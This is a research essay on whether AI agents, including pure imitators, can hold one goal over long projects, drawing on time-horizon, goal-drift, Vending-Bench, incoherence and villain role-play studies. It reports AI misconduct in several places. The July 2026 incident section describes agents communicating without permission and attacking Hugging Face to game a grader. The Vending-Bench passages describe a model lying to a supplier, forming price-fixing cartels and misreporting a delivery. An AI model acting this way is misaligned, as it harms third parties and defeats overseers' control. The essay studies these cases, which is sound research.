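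None of these leading models is a pure imitator, and reinforcement learning has driven much of their progress in programming and mathematics. The closest to pure imitators in METR's original measurements are among the oldest models, the base models GPT-2 and GPT-3. Horizons in early 2020 were a few seconds. Reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole increase from seconds to days, because those models were also far smaller than today's. The comparison is now harder to repeat because METR (2026) dropped many of the older models in its January update, some of them because they would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

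### From a week to a year

A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 50 times a horizon of 40 hours. What a 50 percent chance at a week implies for a year depends on the shape of the curve. METR's curve has the form

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. METR's earlier finding that horizons at 50 percent are four to six times as long as those at 80 percent implies a β between about 0.8 and 1. The chance of finishing a year-long project would then be 2 to 5 percent. Under the half-life rule, it would be 2<sup>−50</sup>, or about one in a quadrillion.

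Neither figure is a forecast, because no task in the data is nearly that long. But they do show that we can infer little from a one-week horizon about whether an agent could finish a year-long project. If the project has 50 weekly stages and one failure ruins it, the agent would need to succeed at each stage 98.6 percent of the time to have an even chance of finishing.

Retrying helps less than a 50 percent success rate suggests. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A year-long project would probably include some stages that the agent always fails, and retrying would not get it past them.

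METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes a real project hard. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR acknowledges none of its original tasks involved other agents and very few punished mistakes. A secret project to harm people involves both. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50 percent is a low bar for reliability and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

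Records of everyday use suggest that the gap is large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates from company data that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Some of the failures may come from vague requests, and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for that. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

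The horizon's growth may matter more than its current length. If it kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 to 2,000 hours in about 20 months. We could infer a good deal about future agents from that growth, but almost nothing about whether imitation alone could produce them.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a capable model on human demonstrations alone and then tests it on projects longer than any in those demonstrations. The Minecraft and NetHack imitators were small. Xiao and colleagues started from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and the models that METR found to have long horizons have had a great deal of it.

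Researchers would start with a large base model whose training text contains as little AI-written material as possible, because recent web text includes the output of many models trained by reinforcement learning, and the base model would copy them too. They would then train the model on complete records of people's projects lasting up to perhaps a week, including failed and abandoned ones. Finally, they would test it on harmless projects that take people a month, such as building and maintaining software while its users keep changing their minds.

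Three further versions would show where any success came from. The first would give the imitator only its context window, the second would put the same weights in a scaffold with notes and a goal file, and the third would add reinforcement learning. People would attempt the same projects, because the comparison that matters is between an imitator and the people it copied.

A reasonable number of runs could answer much of the question, since an imitator that failed all of 60 independent attempts would very probably have a true success rate below 5 percent. If it did well on projects of up to a week but much worse on slightly longer ones, that would support the view that imitation misses something about sustained agency. Steady performance well past a week would support the view that good imitation captures it. If the imitator kept going only with a scaffold, the persistence would be coming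 from the scaffold.

The main obstacles to this experiment are that complete records are scarce and developers have little commercial reason to leave out a training method that works. A safety institute or a university would probably have to pay for the experiment.

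## Whether AI agents hold to one goal over long runs

An agent may be able to do every step of a long project and still lose track of its purpose. METR's time horizons don't distinguish this from a lack of skill, because the agent fails the task either way. A few studies test more directly whether agents keep track of their purpose, but nearly all the models they test have had training beyond imitation.

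### Drifting from an assigned goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from an assigned goal during a long run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each agent's assigned goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, and no share served both goals. Over 30 steps, each representing three months of trading, the agents read news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but did not order them to switch to it.

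The drift score compares each run with one without such pressure. An agent that put 80 percent of its money into suitable shares without pressure and 60 percent with it would score 0.2. Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each setting. With a simple statement of the goal in the instructions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. Drift almost disappeared when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

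Goal drift reappeared in a harder test, where the agent had to pursue the opposite goal temporarily, for up to 64 steps, then notice that this phase was over and return to its original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable shares after the switch, even after more than 90,000 tokens of contrary behaviour. At worst, it was slow to sell a few shares it no longer needed.

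The agents may have drifted because the original instruction was too far back in the text. To test this, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift went away. They then restored the first phase but replaced the agents' replies with random text. The more of these random replies the agents had seen, the more they drifted. Arike and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly continuing the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

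If they are right, pure imitators should be especially prone to drift, because their training teaches them to continue whatever pattern the text contains. Repeating past behaviour looks like commitment to a goal only while the goal requires the same behaviour. Breivik had to do something different after each setback, so an agent that mostly repeated itself would have kept to his old plan and stopped pursuing the aim behind it.

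Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading test on newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored drift at each step from the current portfolio:

$$D_t = \frac12 - \frac12\cdot\frac{G_t - C_t}{B_t}$$

Here *G* is the money in shares that suit the assigned goal, *C* the money in shares that suit the competing goal, and *B* the total budget. A fund with 90 percent in suitable shares and 10 percent in the others scores 0.1. With firmly worded instructions, every newer model scored at or very close to zero for all 30 steps.

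The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. When they reasoned before acting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but pursued it badly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the right goal. When the handover came after a long switching test, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

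In a scaffold, one weak session could therefore pass its drift on to stronger sessions that would not have drifted by themselves. Menon and colleagues also tested the effect in a simulated emergency room and found that its size depended heavily on the setting.

The direction in which an agent drifts may also depend on its training. In the original experiments, the messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train assistants to show. An assistant with a harmful goal might therefore drift towards a better one. A pure imitator has not had that training, so it would drift towards whatever the surrounding text suggested.

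### A year of running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents over a long run on a job that is easy on any one day. Each agent started with $500 and ran a simulated vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent ordered stock by email, set prices and collected the takings. It could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep unlimited notes. Every model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages, and most runs took five to ten hours of real time.

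Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the job, who worked for five hours. But Sonnet's results varied widely, and in at least one run it sold nothing. In its shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it had not arrived, failed to stock the machine and declared the business closed. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. On average, every model stopped selling before its runs ended.

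Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and the moment when the agent's history outgrew its context window, so they doubt that a lack of memory caused them. Notes did not prevent the collapses either. Sonnet wrote long daily summaries but never reread them.

Real businesses were no easier for agents to run at first. According to *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, agents running real vending operations struggled with long-term planning, and none made a meaningful profit even though staff regularly stepped in.

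A second version of the simulation lasts a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' calculated estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. The newest result comes from a variant in which three models ran competing machines. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18 percent of the estimate, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because competition tends to push prices down.

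An agent that ends the year with $11,000 has probably kept to its goal throughout, and poor business decisions likely explain most of the remaining gap. In early 2025 runs, agents often lost track of the goal.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Neither simulation shows directly whether an agent fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running models on the same task many times and splitting their error into two parts:

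$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the average result lies from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence".

Suppose three bookkeeping agents are each meant to transfer £100 a day. The first always sends £90. Its squared error is 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. The second sends £90 on half the days and £110 on the rest. Its squared error is also 100, but its average is exactly right, so all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. The third alternates between £98 and £86. Its average is £8 short, so bias accounts for 64 of its squared error of 100 and variance for the other 36, which makes its incoherence 0.36. The first agent behaves as if it were pursuing a slightly different goal, while the second seems to have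 the right goal but cannot carry it out reliably.

Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this split to science and general knowledge questions, software tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They were more incoherent when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were more incoherent, though hardly less accurate.

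Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. The larger models were not necessarily more erratic overall, because incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as variance falls. For example, if squared bias falls from 64 to 4 and variance from 36 to 16, total error drops from 100 to 20 while incoherence rises from 0.36 to 0.8.

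Averaging several attempts reduces the inconsistent part of the error. With four attempts, the third bookkeeper's variance would fall from 36 to 9, but the squared bias would still be 64. Hägele and colleagues point out that agents acting in the world can rarely do this, because they cannot undo one attempt before making the next.

One of their experiments used pure imitators. The demonstrator was a simple program that looked for the lowest point of a mathematical valley,

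$$f(x) = \tfrac12\,(x-b)^{\top}A\,(x-b)$$

where *b* is the lowest point and *A* determines how steep the valley is in each direction. From wherever it was, the program took a step of fixed length in the steepest direction downhill. Transformers of various sizes learned to predict its next step from its current position, and then had to find the bottom by following their own predictions.

Incoherence rose during the runs, although it levelled off in the smaller models once they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck. Larger models came closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues infer that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to sustain a long, coherent series of actions. This supports the view that imitation learners pick up a demonstrator's goal more easily than the persistence to pursue it. However,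 the task is very different from a human project, because the current position always contained everything needed to choose the next step.

They also argue more generally that systems that steadily pursue one fixed objective are an extremely small share of all possible systems, so nobody should expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. This argument is weaker for an AI trained to imitate people, because its training favours systems that behave like people rather than picking one at random, and people do pursue goals, though not very steadily.

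Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, they worry that consistent errors would dominate if developers trained a model towards the wrong objective. Their forecast is also less reassuring if a user deliberately sets a harmful goal, because the agent then causes harm by succeeding, and its inconsistent errors protect the victims.

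### Playing the villain

A copy of a murderer would have to stay in character before it could carry out a murderer's plan. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested how well models play bad people. They took 800 characters from fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels from heroes to villains, and asked leading models to act them in a given scene. Another model listed every lapse from the character and rated its severity from 1 to 5. The score was

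$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where *D* is the sum of the ratings, *D<sub>m</sub>* is the worst single rating and *T* is the number of turns the character spoke. A performance with lapses rated 3 and 2 over four turns would score 2.8.

Heroes averaged 3.21, flawed but good characters 3.14, egoists 2.71 and villains 2.62. Most of the drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists, and villains scored only slightly lower. The models often replaced cunning with open aggression. In one scene, two schemers should have probed each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats.

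Yi and colleagues attribute the models' poor performance as villains to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation. They note that the Claude models, known for strong safety training, did much worse at playing villains than their general rankings would suggest. The scarcity of villains in fiction does not explain the results well. Villains make up only 2.6 percent of the portrayals in the collection they used, but egoists are slightly more common than heroes, and models still played egoists badly.

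Other details fit the explanation less well. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3, not a Claude model, had the two lowest scores for villains. Loyal characters received average penalties of 3.42 to 3.74, at least as high as those for manipulative egoists and villains, and it is not obvious why safety training would suppress loyalty. Playing a manipulator may also be harder, because the model must track what the character wants, what he pretends to want and what the other person believes.

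None of the ranked models was a base model, so the study cannot show whether safety training or a limit of imitation made the models worse at playing villains. To find out, researchers would need to give the same scenes to a base model and to the assistant built from it. If only the assistant played villains worse than heroes, the cause would be its later training. If both did, the cause would be a limit of imitation or the roles themselves. Kang and colleagues found that assistant training makes models less like people, so that training probably explains at least part of the drop. The scenes are also short, so even a perfect score would not show that a model could stay in character for a month.

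A model that plays a villain poorly in such scenes may still behave badly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how a later Claude model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It did these things for profit, without being told to play a villain.

### The July 2026 incident

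In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI carried out a harmful project that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them began communicating without permission, and about 700 joined an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

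The agents communicated from 8 July until at least 13 July, the end of the period METR examined. Their attack gathered pace on 11 July. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down. The attack ended the next day, when Hugging Face locked out the rest. Agents had used similar channels during training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but METR did not investigate either.

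The shared purpose seems to have come from the test. Its designers estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks had no legitimate solution, so many agents had the same reason to look for a way to fool the grader. They were looking in Hugging Face's systems for clues about the grading. METR used AI models to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. The reasons included interest in the grader for 97 agents and helping other agents for 21. METR's list of motives does not include harming Hugging Face.

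The purpose also outlasted individual agents. The agent that set up the main channel passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more of its budget left. The newcomer then directed hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. The agents had improvised something like a scaffold, with notes, handovers and a division of labour.

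The agents kept pursuing a passing grade after abandoning the rules for earning one, so whether they held to one goal depends on which goal is meant. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and they often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond this. Ethical doubts very rarely stopped them, though METR found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part.

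Reinforcement learning can produce this sort of behaviour. About 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and OpenAI withheld some details of its training. A researcher also told METR that the agents' training had in some cases included cooperation with other agents. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened such misbehaviour.

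For these reasons, the incident is weak evidence about pure imitators. An imitator might also cheat on an impossible test, or join others who were already cheating, because people do both. But its training would not have rewarded it for persisting until it passed. The incident shows that a group of agents can sustain a harmful project for days, but not how much of that ability came from copying people.

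### Simulated years and real days

These runs measure length in such different ways that comparing them with human projects takes some care.

| Test | Length | Parts of sustained agency measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trading simulation | Up to 74 steps, or eighteen and a half simulated years | Keeping a goal, and adapting when the goal switches |
| First vending simulation | Up to 222 simulated days in about 5 to 10 real hours | All four, combined in one score |
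| Second vending simulation | One simulated year | All four, combined in one score |
| Repeated questions and software tasks | One question or task at a time | None directly, only the consistency of results |
| Copied search for the lowest point | One short search | Keeping a goal |
| Villain scenes | One scene | None, only likeness to a character |
| July 2026 incident | At least five real days | All four, in a group and without controls |

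In simulated time, the trading agents pursued one goal for much longer than Breivik's fifteen months, but even the longest of those runs came to little more than 100,000 tokens, about one working day of thought at 150 words a minute. In the longest vending run, 2,000 messages covered 222 days, or about nine a day, and the agent could skip to the next morning with one command. Breivik had to live through the days when nothing happened and stay committed while his money ran out. Simulated time tests neither, though a real agent on a long project might not need such patience, since software can leave it switched off until there is something to do.

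The July incident lasted five days in real time, close to the week or so that Lubitz spent planning and about a ninetieth of Breivik's fifteen months. But the agents worked in parallel. If each of the 700 attackers spent only one day on the attack, together they put in almost two years of work. A large group can therefore make up for a short run when the work divides easily, as a search for weaknesses does. Extra agents help much less with waiting for a delivery or gaining someone's trust, which take about as long however many agents there are.
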